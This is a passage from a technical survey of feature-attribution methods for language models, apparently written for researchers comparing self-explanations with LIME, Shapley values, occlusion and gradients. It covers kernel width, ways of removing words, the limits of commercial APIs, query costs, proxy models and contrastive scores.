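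The LIME paper also describes two limits. If a model responds to something other than the presence of individual parts, such as the sepia tint of a whole photograph, no list of parts can explain it. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. The four-word classifier has the second problem because its two words of praise overlap.

### The kernel width decides who gets credit

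With four words, sampling is unnecessary. Each row of the table shows the least-squares coefficients for the stated inputs and weights.

| Inputs and weights | "superb" | "delightful" | "slow" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The review and its four single deletions, equal weights | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| All 16 subsets, ν = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.98 | 0.02 |
| All 16 subsets, ν = 0.25 (default) | 0.62 | 0.62 | −1.02 | −0.02 |
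| All 16 subsets, equal weights | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, five inputs determine five unknowns (four coefficients and a constant), so the fit is exact and reproduces occlusion. In the last row, a word's coefficient is the average score with the word minus the average score without it. The praise adds 2 points whenever "superb" is present and 1 point on average when it is absent, because "delightful" is still there half the time, so the coefficient of "superb" is 1.

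The classifier is the same in all four rows, and the width alone determines whether the two decisive words receive full credit, some credit or none.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how well the linear model fits, but in this example the fit is a misleading guide to whether the width is good. The linear model in the first row fits its five inputs perfectly but gives the praise no credit. The model in the last row, z1 + z2 − z3, gives the praise full credit, but it is wrong by 0.5 on all 16 inputs and accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores. For the original review it predicts 1, when the true score is 0.5.

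LIME also samples very short and nearly complete texts more often than a uniform draw over subsets would, because it first draws the number of deletions. It never draws the original review, at least in the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse. With this sampling and a very large width, the coefficients approach 1.17, 1.17, −0.83 and 0.17, so "film" receives a little undeserved credit. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, for models built from the presence of a few words, such undeserved credit shrinks as the number of distinct words grows.

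### What theory says about LIME's settings

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the version of LIME for tables. This version divides each column into four ranges, draws artificial rows, and records for each column whether the new value falls in the same range as the original, rather than whether a feature is present or absent. It then fits a weighted linear model to those yes-or-no variables.

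Their main result is that when the model being explained is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's true slopes, and columns that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. However, the constant of proportionality differs between columns and depends on the width. They tested f(x) = 10x1 − 10x2 with ten columns, eight of them irrelevant. At a width of 1, LIME gave about 11.4 for the first column and −4.1 for the second, although the true slopes are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared while the first remained.

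The reason is in their formula, where each coefficient is the slope multiplied by the difference between two weighted averages of the column's values, one inside the original's range and one outside it. Changing the width changes both averages, and at a particular width they can be equal, which makes the coefficient zero however steep the slope is. This can happen at an ordinary-looking width, and a user who sees sensible values for the other columns has no reason to suspect it.

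LIME also fails at extreme widths. If the width is very large, LIME approximates the whole model with one straight line. If it is very small, only artificial rows in the same ranges as the original have any weight, so the yes-or-no variables are constant and there is nothing to fit. Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled way to choose a value in between and advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

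LIME's explanations of text also depend on the kernel width. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counts against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They call the default width unsatisfactory in many respects, but some of their results are reassuring. For a model that returns 1 if "food" is present, or if both "about" and "everything" are, LIME gives those three words large coefficients and the rest values near zero. They also prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values with enough samples, although the number the proof requires grows very quickly for longer texts and narrower kernels.

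These proofs cover simple models whose workings are already known. They give reason to trust LIME to find a word that matters by itself, but much less reason to trust its ranking of words that overlap or interact. Researchers who use LIME as a baseline should report the kernel width and repeat the main result at several others, because a self-explanation that beats LIME at one width might lose at another.

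### Averaging over every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Here the players are the words and the winnings are the score. The method starts with an empty review, adds the words one at a time in some order, and records how much each word changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order, and a word's Shapley value is the average of its changes.

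Four words have 24 orders. "Superb" adds 2 in the 12 orders where it comes before "delightful" and nothing in the other 12, so its average is 1. The same holds for "delightful". "Slow" always takes away 1 and "film" never changes anything. The Shapley values are

1, 1, −1, 0

Many orders lead to the same comparison, so the usual formula runs over subsets:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ F(S with i) − F(S) ]

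Here M is the number of features, S is any subset that leaves out feature i, and |S| is its size. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. For "superb", only the subsets without "delightful" contribute. The empty set has a share of 1/4, and {"slow"}, {"film"} and {"slow", "film"} have 1/12 each. These shares add up to 1/2, and multiplying by the 2 points gained gives 1.

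Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the best-known argument for preferring this average to others. They consider all explanations that add up one number per present feature plus a constant, which include those of LIME and DeepLIFT, and require three properties:

- Local accuracy: the numbers and the constant add up to the model's actual score for the input.
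- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its number must not fall.

Only Shapley values satisfy all three. Local accuracy is much like the completeness requirement of integrated gradients. In the example, local accuracy requires a constant of −0.5, the score of the empty review. The equally weighted LIME fit has the same four coefficients but a constant of 0, so it predicts 1.

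The theorem is limited because it assumes that one number per feature is the right form for an explanation and that a way to remove features has already been chosen. The example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues also showed that two systems can have the same Shapley values but need different changes to reverse their decisions. Occlusion can distinguish such systems. A classifier that computes z1 + z2 − z3 − 0.5 has the same Shapley values as the four-word classifier, but its occlusion values are 1, 1, −1, 0 instead of 0, 0, −1, 0. When a feature has a large Shapley value but an occlusion value of zero, this therefore suggests that another feature can take its place.

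### Kernel SHAP

An exact calculation needs the score of every subset, and M features have 2 to the power M of them. Twenty words already need more than a million runs of the model. One approximation is to average over a random sample of orders. Lundberg and Lee propose another, Kernel SHAP, which turns the problem into the kind of regression that LIME uses. Shapley values are the solution to a weighted least-squares fit with no complexity penalty and the kernel

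π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|)·|S|·(M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. For four words, the weight is 0.25 for a subset of one word, 0.125 for two and 0.25 for three. For the empty and the full review the formula divides by zero, and the infinite weight means that the fit must match those two scores exactly. This enforces local accuracy.

LIME's kernel gives a text less weight as more words are removed, whereas the Shapley kernel gives the most weight to texts that keep almost none or almost all of their words. Nearly empty texts show what a word does by itself, and nearly complete texts show what it adds to all the others. Fitting the 16 subsets with the Shapley kernel again gives 1, 1, −1, 0.

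To save computation, Kernel SHAP runs the model on only a sample of the subsets. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that most subsets have very little weight, so the method samples them with probabilities that follow the kernel. With 20 words, a given single-word subset has nearly 50,000 times the weight of a given ten-word subset. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes the result as an ordinary linear fit to perturbed inputs from that distribution, which makes the choice of distribution the main difference from LIME.

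*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares the regression with averaging over sampled orders on two decision trees, one that uses all 10 of its features and one that uses 3 of 100. The regression estimated the Shapley values much more accurately on both. Both methods, like LIME, have random error because they rely on sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME's users should not overlook this uncertainty.

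In the four-word example, integrated gradients, Shapley values and the equally weighted LIME fit all give 1, 1, −1, 0, but only because no more than two words overlap. If there were a third word of praise, and still only the first one present added 2 points, Shapley values would give each praise word 0.67 and the LIME fit would give each 0.5. The methods can still roughly agree in real models. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth image models, LIME's value for a patch is close to the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels.

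### How to remove a word

So far, removing a word has meant setting a variable to 0, which works for the four-word classifier. Real models have no such variable. Suppose we want to remove "superb" from the input "a superb but slow film". One option is to delete it, which leaves "a but slow film". Another is to replace the word with a mask token, or its embedding with a vector of zeros. A third is to substitute other words that could stand there, such as "long" or "clever", and average the scores.

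Deletion measures how the model responds to a broken sentence, while substitution measures how it responds to a different sentence. Their attributions can therefore differ even when neither contains a mistake.

Lundberg and Lee define the score of a subset as the model's expected output over the possible values of the missing features, given those that remain. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the rules of probability, and they treat several simpler options as approximations to it. But it requires knowing how the features depend on each other, so Kernel SHAP usually assumes they are independent and replaces the missing values with values from other examples. In a table of loan applicants, this can create an applicant who is 20 years old and has 30 years of work experience.

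Such an input resembles nothing in the training data, and neither does "a but slow film" for a model trained on edited prose. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to using such inputs because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data. If a version of BERT is trained to judge the sentiment of single words and then explained by masking them, every attribution compares a word's score with the score of the mask token, which never appeared in that training. The mask token's score depends on accidents such as the random seed, and so does the attribution. Hase, Xie and Bansal are not convinced by the common objection that nobody can tell whether the score fell because information was lost or because the input was strange, since for one finished model the replacement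 did cause the fall, whatever the reason.

They then compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten models each of BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on each of two tasks, judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell, treating a smaller drop as a sign that the inputs were less unnatural. Replacing tokens with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to them worked best. Deleting tokens, the usual choice with LIME, was up to 4.7 points worse than the best option for RoBERTa on film reviews. Replacing them with zero vectors was up to 10.5 points worse for BERT on the same task. Averaging over substitutes from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse.

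The last result needs careful interpretation because substitutes can form a natural sentence with a different meaning, which would also lower accuracy. The experiment is better evidence about the other four options, which add no new words to the text. It also doesn't directly show what to do with current LLMs, most of which have no mask token and have seen far more fragmentary text than these classifiers.

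Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on inputs with most of their tokens removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on the reduced inputs. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words. But it produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

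The retrained models also helped show how much unnatural inputs affect tests of explanations. Hase and colleagues searched at random for sets of words whose removal lowered the model's confidence. On a task of answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, confidence fell by 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for retrained ones. Part of the larger fall probably reflects how ordinary models react to text with words removed. In the same experiments, LIME did better than integrated gradients, but random search with the same computing budget usually beat LIME at finding a few words that preserved the prediction by themselves. Random search has an advantage because it directly optimises the quantity being tested, but the result is still a reason not to assume that LIME's top words are the best available answer.

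### Letting a language model fill the gaps

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Polat and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to avoid the broken sentences that deleting words can produce. It keeps LIME's rows of 1s and 0s and its linear fit, but has Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the deleted parts. Words marked 1 must stay unchanged, and Claude fills each gap so that the sentence remains fluent. It writes 20 perturbed inputs per text, half of which should preserve the classifier's answer and half of which should push it towards a different one. For the latter half, the prompt forbids synonyms of the important words, because otherwise Claude tends to replace "terrible" with "poor". *LIME-LLM* weights each perturbed input by its closeness to the original text, using both shared words and similarity of meaning.

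An earlier method, LLiMe, uses a language model to paraphrase the whole text. Mihaila and colleagues object that a paraphrase changes grammar, tone and vocabulary together, so a regression can't separate their effects on the score. Keeping the other words fixed improves on LLiMe in this respect.

They report that LIME-LLM outperforms LIME by 34–135% in ROC-AUC. Here, ROC-AUC is the chance that a word people marked as important gets a higher attribution than a word they did not mark. Random attributions would score about 0.5 on average. The table covers BERT classifiers on 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences).

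| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

These figures measure agreement with people, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues describe them as explanation fidelity. A classifier can reach the right answer through words that no person would mark, as the newsgroup classifier did, and a faithful explanation of it would score badly on this measure. Testing only texts that the classifier got right reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

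The percentages are also relative to a very weak LIME. The 135% comes from CoLA, where LIME-LLM has its lowest score and LIME is far below chance. Mihaila and colleagues blame broken sentences, but noise from broken sentences should push a ranking towards 0.5, and LIME's score of 0.255 means that it ranked the marked words systematically below the others. One possible cause is a reversed sign. If the LIME values were all for one fixed class, such as "grammatical", they would point the wrong way on the CoLA sample, which contains only ungrammatical sentences. They would also tend to point the wrong way on HateXplain, where the sample excludes normal posts. On SST-2, they would point the wrong way for half of the balanced sample, giving a score near 0.5. The table shows this pattern. Because CoLA has two classes, reversing the sign would turn 0.255 into 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. This is a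 guess, since Mihaila and colleagues don't state which class LIME explained, but the gain over LIME shouldn't be relied on until someone has checked it.

The kernel width raises a similar doubt. They say they ran LIME at its default of 0.75, but Mardaoui and Garreau give the default for text as 25. The 0.75 comes from the version for tabular data, where the software multiplies it by a factor that depends on the number of columns. If they used 0.75 in the text version, a 20-word sentence with one word deleted would get a weight of only 0.003, and LIME would be close to plain occlusion. The 0.75 may just be an error in the write-up.

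The comparison with integrated gradients is fairer but close. LIME-LLM leads by 0.016, 0.048 and 0.058 in ROC-AUC. A second measure, PR-AUC, depends more on whether the top-ranked words are among those people marked. On that measure, integrated gradients leads on SST-2 (0.483 to 0.425) and HateXplain (0.491 to 0.485) and trails on CoLA (0.402 to 0.457). The results table gives a margin of error only for LIME, and 50 texts per dataset is a small sample for gaps of this size. Mihaila and colleagues don't report the reference input, the number of steps or the score they used for integrated gradients, all of which can change its result. With GPT-4.1 in place of Claude, LIME-LLM falls behind integrated gradients on SST-2 and HateXplain.

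It is also unclear how the human markings were made. The main text says that two people labelled the SST-2 and CoLA test sentences independently, but an appendix says that they verified markings produced by an earlier Claude model. If the appendix is right, the markings may favour an explainer built on Claude.

LIME-LLM also measures something different from ordinary LIME. To change the classifier's answer, it favors masking words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and prompts for replacements that push the answer the other way. A high value for "superb" may then reflect the effect of changing it to "dreadful" rather than the effect of leaving it out. The language model's associations between words and sentiment also influence the explanation before the classifier has scored any perturbed input. This makes LIME-LLM a questionable baseline for a self-explanation,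 because both may rely on the same general information about which words usually matter.

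## Which methods need a model's weights, and what the others cost

Among post-hoc methods, only gradient methods need a model's internals. LIME, occlusion, Shapley values and LIME-LLM need only outputs from the model they explain, though LIME-LLM also needs a second language model to write its perturbed inputs. People often claim that self-explanation is the only choice for a model that customers query through an API, but this wrongly assumes that all post-hoc methods need internals. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods like LIME as the only viable post-hoc option for closed models, and identifies their cost as the obstacle.

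The table sorts the methods by the model access each one needs. A user with the access listed in one row can also use the methods in the rows below it.

| Access | Methods | Work to explain one 40-word input |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation | One forward and one backward pass, or one pair per step for integrated gradients |
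| Output probabilities | Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values | 41 calls for occlusion, often 1,000 to 5,000 for LIME |
| Answers only | The same three, applied to single answers or to the share of each answer | 41 calls for occlusion if answers never vary, about 22,800 if they do |
| Prompting | Self-explanation | One call |

The methods in the second row work almost as well with output probabilities as with a model's internals. An API doesn't return logits, but subtracting the log-probabilities of two answers gives the difference between their logits exactly, because both include the same normalizing term, which cancels. The main restriction is that an API user can remove a word only by deleting it or replacing it with other text. Blocking the model's attention to the word, one of the options that worked best for Hase and colleagues, requires control of the model.

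### Why gradients need the weights

Take a network with one input, x, and two layers. The first computes h = ReLU(3x − 1) and the second computes F = 2h. By the chain rule, the derivative of the score is the product of the derivatives of the layers:

dF/dx = dF/dh × dh/dx = 2 × 3 = 6

This holds when 3x − 1 is positive. When it is negative, the ReLU outputs 0, so the derivative is 0. The calculation therefore needs the weights, 2 and 3, and an activation, a value that the network computes internally for this input.

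A language model with L layers has the same structure, with a matrix of derivatives in place of each number:

∂F/∂x = ∂F/∂h_L × ∂h_L/∂h_(L−1) × … × ∂h_1/∂x

Here h_1 to h_L are the layer outputs. Activations matter even more than in the small network, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The derivative of a product ab with respect to a is b, which is an activation. An API returns text and perhaps some log-probabilities, and these don't determine any of the matrices. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation also work backwards through every layer, so they need the same information.

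The usual way to estimate a derivative without knowing the formula is to change the input by a tiny amount ε and compute the finite difference (F(x + ε) − F(x))/ε. This fails with text because words can't be changed by a tiny amount. Replacing "superb" with "excellent" moves the embedding a considerable distance in thousands of coordinates at once.

More queries don't help to find the derivative. In the four-word classifier, replacing z1 with z1² inside the bracket changes no review's score, but for the review "superb slow film" it raises the derivative with respect to "superb" from 2 to 4. Someone who can only submit reviews could submit all 16 possible ones and still not know whether the derivative is 2 or 4.

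Even if an API accepted embeddings, estimating the gradient by finite differences would take 163,841 queries for an input of 40 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, one for each coordinate and one for the original input. A backward pass computes all the derivatives at once. The change in score when one word replaces another is still useful, but it is a form of occlusion and doesn't estimate the gradient.

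### What commercial APIs return in late 2026

The strongest commercial models mostly don't give log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless the reasoning effort, which sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers, is "none". GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, doesn't offer "none", and neither does GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that users can still get log-probabilities from them by turning reasoning off. An attribution computed that way explains how the model answers without reasoning, which may not be how anyone uses it.

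Log-probabilities from a reasoning model would also be less useful than they sound. The probability of an answer to a given input is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written first:

P(answer | input) = Σ P(reasoning | input) × P(answer | input, reasoning)

When a model reasons before answering, the log-probability of its final answer measures only how likely that answer is given the one piece of reasoning the model happened to write. If that reasoning has already concluded "so the review is positive", the probability of "positive" will be close to 1, however likely that answer was before the reasoning began. Estimating that earlier probability requires running the model many times.

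Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API send queries to Claude. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty, without an error, so an experiment that doesn't check the field could run to the end before anyone noticed. It also returns only one answer per call. Anthropic intends the layer mainly for testing and recommends its native API for the full set of features. The features it names are PDF processing, citations, thinking and prompt caching, but not log-probabilities.

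Google announced log-probabilities for the Gemini API on Vertex AI, its cloud service, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but then withdrew them from newer models. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't return them, someone who was apparently Google staff replied that this was intended for all 3.X models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). LossFunctionary got a similar answer about Google's newer Interactions API, which gives developers only the model's top output (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*). Neither reply establishes whether Gemini 4 Argon, which Google made generally available on 13 October 2026, returns log-probabilities.

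Access can also change in the middle of a study. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users report that requests that had worked for Gemini 3 and 3.1 began failing overnight. On OpenAI's forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* includes tests of several models with reasoning turned off. Requests that set only the parameter for alternative tokens succeeded but returned no log-probabilities. Requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though a later request for 20 worked on GPT-5.4.

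Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, wanted to use log-probabilities to measure confidence in classification labels, but got an empty list after forcing the model to answer in a fixed format. An attribution experiment would naturally use such a format, since it limits the answer to one label. Researchers whose baseline depends on log-probabilities should therefore save every value they receive, because they may not be able to collect it again.

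### What sampled answers cost

Without log-probabilities, a user can send the same input many times and take the share of "positive" answers as the score. This share has random error. If two inputs have probabilities p and q, and each gets n answers, the standard error of the difference between their shares is

√[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n]

Suppose the model labels a review positive with probability 0.80, and deleting one word lowers this to 0.75. With n calls for each version of the review, the standard error of the estimated difference is √(0.3475/n). For the difference of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, n must be 4 × 0.3475/0.05² = 556. Occluding each of 40 words requires the full review and 40 shortened ones, so explaining a single prediction takes 41 × 556, or about 22,800, calls.

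Even that gives fairly weak evidence. A true difference of exactly 0.05 would exceed two standard errors only about half the time, and among 40 words with no effect, about two would exceed that threshold by chance. Raising the chance of detecting the difference to 80% takes about 1,120 answers per input and 46,000 calls. A larger effect, such as a fall from 0.80 to 0.60, needs only 40 answers per input, or 1,640 calls.

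Sampling the full review more often than each shortened one reduces the number of calls needed, because every comparison uses the full review. About 2,010 answers for the full review and 344 for each shortened one give the original precision with 15,800 calls.

Deleting many words at once reduces the number of calls further. If each perturbed input keeps a random half of the words, every answer gives some information about all 40. With N perturbed inputs and one answer to each, the difference between the average answer with a given word and without it has a standard error of at most 1/√N, so 1,600 calls are enough for two standard errors of 0.05. For the same reason, LIME can use sampled answers without asking hundreds of times about each perturbed input. But these calls measure a word's effect when about half the other words are missing, which is not what occlusion measures, and the text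 may be so broken that few words have any effect.

If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, one call per input is enough, but the method can then detect only changes of answer. In the four-word classifier, occlusion gives every word 0, because no single deletion changes the answer. Shapley values for the answer are 0.5 for each of the two words of praise and 0 for the other two words, including "slow", which lowers the score without ever changing the answer.

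Users of the newest models have little control over how much answers vary. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting, which controls the randomness of the output, whenever a GPT-6 model uses reasoning. Schmalbach's blog post on Gemini's sampling settings, citing Google's migration guide, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the temperature setting. Users therefore estimate the share of "positive" answers at whatever setting the provider has chosen.

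Liu and colleagues estimate that LIME explanations of 50 examples, with 1,000 queries each, would cost upwards of $100 on GPT-4o. At that rate, one explanation that takes 22,800 calls would cost about $46, not counting any reasoning tokens a newer model generates. Caching lowers the price of input by letting a provider reuse its work on repeated text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a discount for reading from the cache and a 25% surcharge for writing to it. But the model still has to generate every answer, and caching covers only the beginning of a prompt, so with two versions of a review it saves nothing after the first word that differs.

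A gradient for the same review takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and the backward pass needs roughly one to two times as much computation as the forward pass. Integrated gradients with 100 steps takes 100 of each. A self-explanation takes one call, and testing a self-generated counterfactual takes one more, or a few more if answers vary. The computation needed to explain one prediction can therefore differ by a factor of more than 20,000 between methods. This is a strong practical reason to want self-explanations to be faithful, but it isn't evidence that they are.

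### Explaining a cheaper model instead

Liu and colleagues reduce the cost by running LIME or Kernel SHAP on a small, cheap proxy model and using the result to explain the expensive one. They rely on the tendency of language models to respond alike to similar inputs, and first check that the two models are similar enough.

The first check covers a whole task. Both models explain a sample of inputs on which they give the same answer. To measure an explanation's fidelity, Liu and colleagues use it to predict the expensive model's answers to perturbed inputs, and count how often it is right. For each input they compute

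d = fidelity of the proxy's explanation − 0.9 × fidelity of the expensive model's own explanation

They add inputs one at a time, up to 50, until a 95% confidence interval for the average of d excludes zero. The proxy passes if the interval is above zero and fails if it is below. The second check applies to every later input that needs an explanation. If the two models give different answers for that input, the explanation comes from the expensive model instead of the proxy.

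Liu and colleagues tested this on 12 models and report a saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o. Their cost figures give this number only if the proxy runs on the user's own computer and counts as free. At API prices, the average saving across the three main tasks and both methods is about 87% with the best proxy and about 83% with an average proxy that passed the check. The saving is smallest on MMLU, a set of exam questions, at 71% with the average proxy. Small models probably disagree with GPT-4o more often on hard questions, and each disagreement sends the question back to GPT-4o.

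The first check can take 50 explanations from the expensive model, which would cost the full $100 in the example above. It often stops sooner, but the method saves money mainly when there are hundreds of inputs to explain. A study that compares explanations on 50 texts might save nothing.

The next table shows the loss of fidelity. For each model LIME queried, it gives the percentage of GPT-4o's answers to perturbed inputs that LIME's explanations predicted correctly. Qwen 2.5 is a family of open models from Alibaba.

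| Task | GPT-4o itself | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 91.7 | 86.4 | 89.6 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 88.0 | 82.2 | 80.8 |
| Natural Questions | 97.7 | 91.5 | 89.4 |
| Full film reviews | 78.4 | 73.5 | 70.9 |
| Fake news | 84.0 | 80.2 | 78.3 |
| Web Questions | 90.1 | 85.2 | 84.3 |

Liu and colleagues summarise this as over 90% fidelity, meaning the proxy's figure is at least 90% of GPT-4o's. The loss looks larger when we count errors. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, GPT-4o's explanation is wrong 2.3% of the time and the 7B proxy's 10.6% of the time. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a good ranking of the words, because when most deletions don't change the answer, an explanation that always predicts the original answer scores well.

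Their practical tests are more convincing because they measure the effect on GPT-4o itself. In one test, they added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompt until its accuracy fell below 80%, then removed the examples with negative attributions. On film-review sentences, accuracy rose to 94.0% with the proxy's attributions and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% when examples were removed at random. In another test, they removed as many examples as possible while keeping at least 90% of GPT-4o's performance. The proxy did less well in this test. For chemistry questions, they could remove 41.0% of the examples using its attributions, compared with 49.2% using GPT-4o's own and 29.0% at random.

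These tests need only a rough ranking of whole examples. A baseline for self-explanation has to be right about particular words in a particular input. A proxy is riskier here because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose the four-word classifier is the expensive model and the proxy computes z1 + z2 − z3 − 0.5. Both give the full review a score of 0.5 and classify it as positive, so the input passes the second check. Deleting "superb" changes the proxy's answer but not the expensive model's. If the expensive model correctly explained that "superb" alone was not decisive, a comparison with the proxy would count that explanation against it.

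A proxy is also least likely to reproduce quirks of the model being explained, such as a shortcut that model learned from its own training data, and these may be what the user wants an explanation to reveal. Liu and colleagues themselves expect small and large models to match less well on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. When a self-explanation disagrees with a proxy's attribution, the self-explanation may be wrong or the two models may work differently, and the comparison doesn't show which. Researchers who are free to choose their model can avoid this problem by using one with open weights and getting both the attribution and the self-explanation from it.

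## Applying the methods to a model that writes text

A review classifier returns one number for a fixed list of features. With a model that writes text, the user has to decide which number to explain, how to divide the prompt into features, and what to do with any reasoning the model writes before it answers. Each decision can change the attributions, and the choice of number can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution.

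### Why "yes" instead of "no"

The simplest score is the log-probability of one answer token. Suppose someone gives a model a film review and asks whether the reviewer would watch the film again. One sentence of the review is "I might see it again, but only on television." With that sentence present, the model's first word is "yes" with probability 0.60 and "no" with probability 0.30. The remaining 0.10 goes to openings such as "The review doesn't say". Without the sentence, the three probabilities are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. Occlusion then gives the sentence these values:

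| Score | With the sentence | Without it | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| log P(yes) | −0.51 | −0.69 | 0.18 |
| log P(yes) − log P(no) | 0.69 | 1.61 | −0.92 |

The sentence bears directly on the question, so it makes both "yes" and "no" more likely, and its score for "yes" alone is positive. But it raises the likelihood of "no" more, so its score for the difference, "yes" minus "no", is negative. Someone who wanted a "no" and trusted the first score would delete the sentence, which would raise the odds of "yes" over "no" from 2:1 to 5:1.

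Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed using the difference as the score. They call the word the model chose the target, t, and the alternative the foil, f. For occlusion, the contrastive attribution of feature i is

[q(t | x) − q(t | x without i)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x without i)]

where q is the model's output for a word, such as its logit. Input times gradient works the same way, as the attribution for the target minus the attribution for the foil. With a gradient norm, the user has to subtract the two gradients before taking the norm, and the result still has no sign.

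In the main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually gives the most credit to "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". When the foil is "crying", the contrastive attribution points to "dog", and when the foil is "walking", it points to "stop".

Yin and Neubig also tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one word and of which only one is grammatical. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive attributions generally ranked such words higher than ordinary attributions did, and the ordinary ones didn't always beat random values. In a second test, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Their accuracy was 61.4% without an explanation, 64.0% with input times gradient and 65.6% with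 its contrastive version. Yin and Neubig report the last gain, of 1.6 points, as statistically significant. But each figure comes from 800 guesses, so a simple standard error for the difference is about 2.4 points, which makes the grammatical test the better evidence.

Yin and Neubig also distinguish contrastive from counterfactual explanations. The contrastive score doesn't supply the new wording, but it is the closest an attribution comes to the counterfactual question, because a model that picks the likelier of "yes" and "no" changes its answer from "yes" to "no" exactly when the difference between the two falls below zero.

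The result also depends on the foil. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* that a contrastive explanation can identify the label a feature is useful for and the alternative it is useful against. Suppose deleting another sentence leaves "yes" with a probability of 0.20, "no" with 0.10 and other openings with 0.70. The odds of "yes" over "no" are still 2 to 1, so the contrastive attribution is 0, although the model now usually gives no definite answer. Users should therefore check how much probability lies outside the two answers they compare.

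### Answers of many tokens

The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the answer so far:

log P(answer | x) = Σ log P(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

This sum reflects the model's wording as well as its decision. For example, suppose the model answers "The review is positive". If deleting "superb" from the input lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.8 to 0.6, the sum falls by 0.29. If deleting the instruction "Answer in a full sentence" lowers the probability of "The" from 0.5 to 0.05, the sum falls by 2.30. The instruction then appears eight times as important as "superb", although it has nothing to do with the decision.

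A better score uses only the part of the answer that matters. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) lets the user select a statement within the response and scores its probability given everything the model wrote before it. To explain a verdict, the user can keep "The review is" fixed and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. This also avoids comparing complete answers of different lengths, where the longer one tends to have a lower probability because it has more tokens.

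Gradient methods have a further problem with long answers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* says that noise can accumulate when a method computes attributions at each generation step. The paper cites earlier work for this and doesn't test it separately. To see how it could happen, suppose a prompt word has a gradient norm of 2 for one of 100 answer tokens and 0.1 for each of the other 99, while an irrelevant word has 0.1 for all 100. The relevant word's value is 20 times as large at that one token, but summed over the whole answer, the values are 11.9 and 10. This affects signed attributions less because their errors partly cancel.

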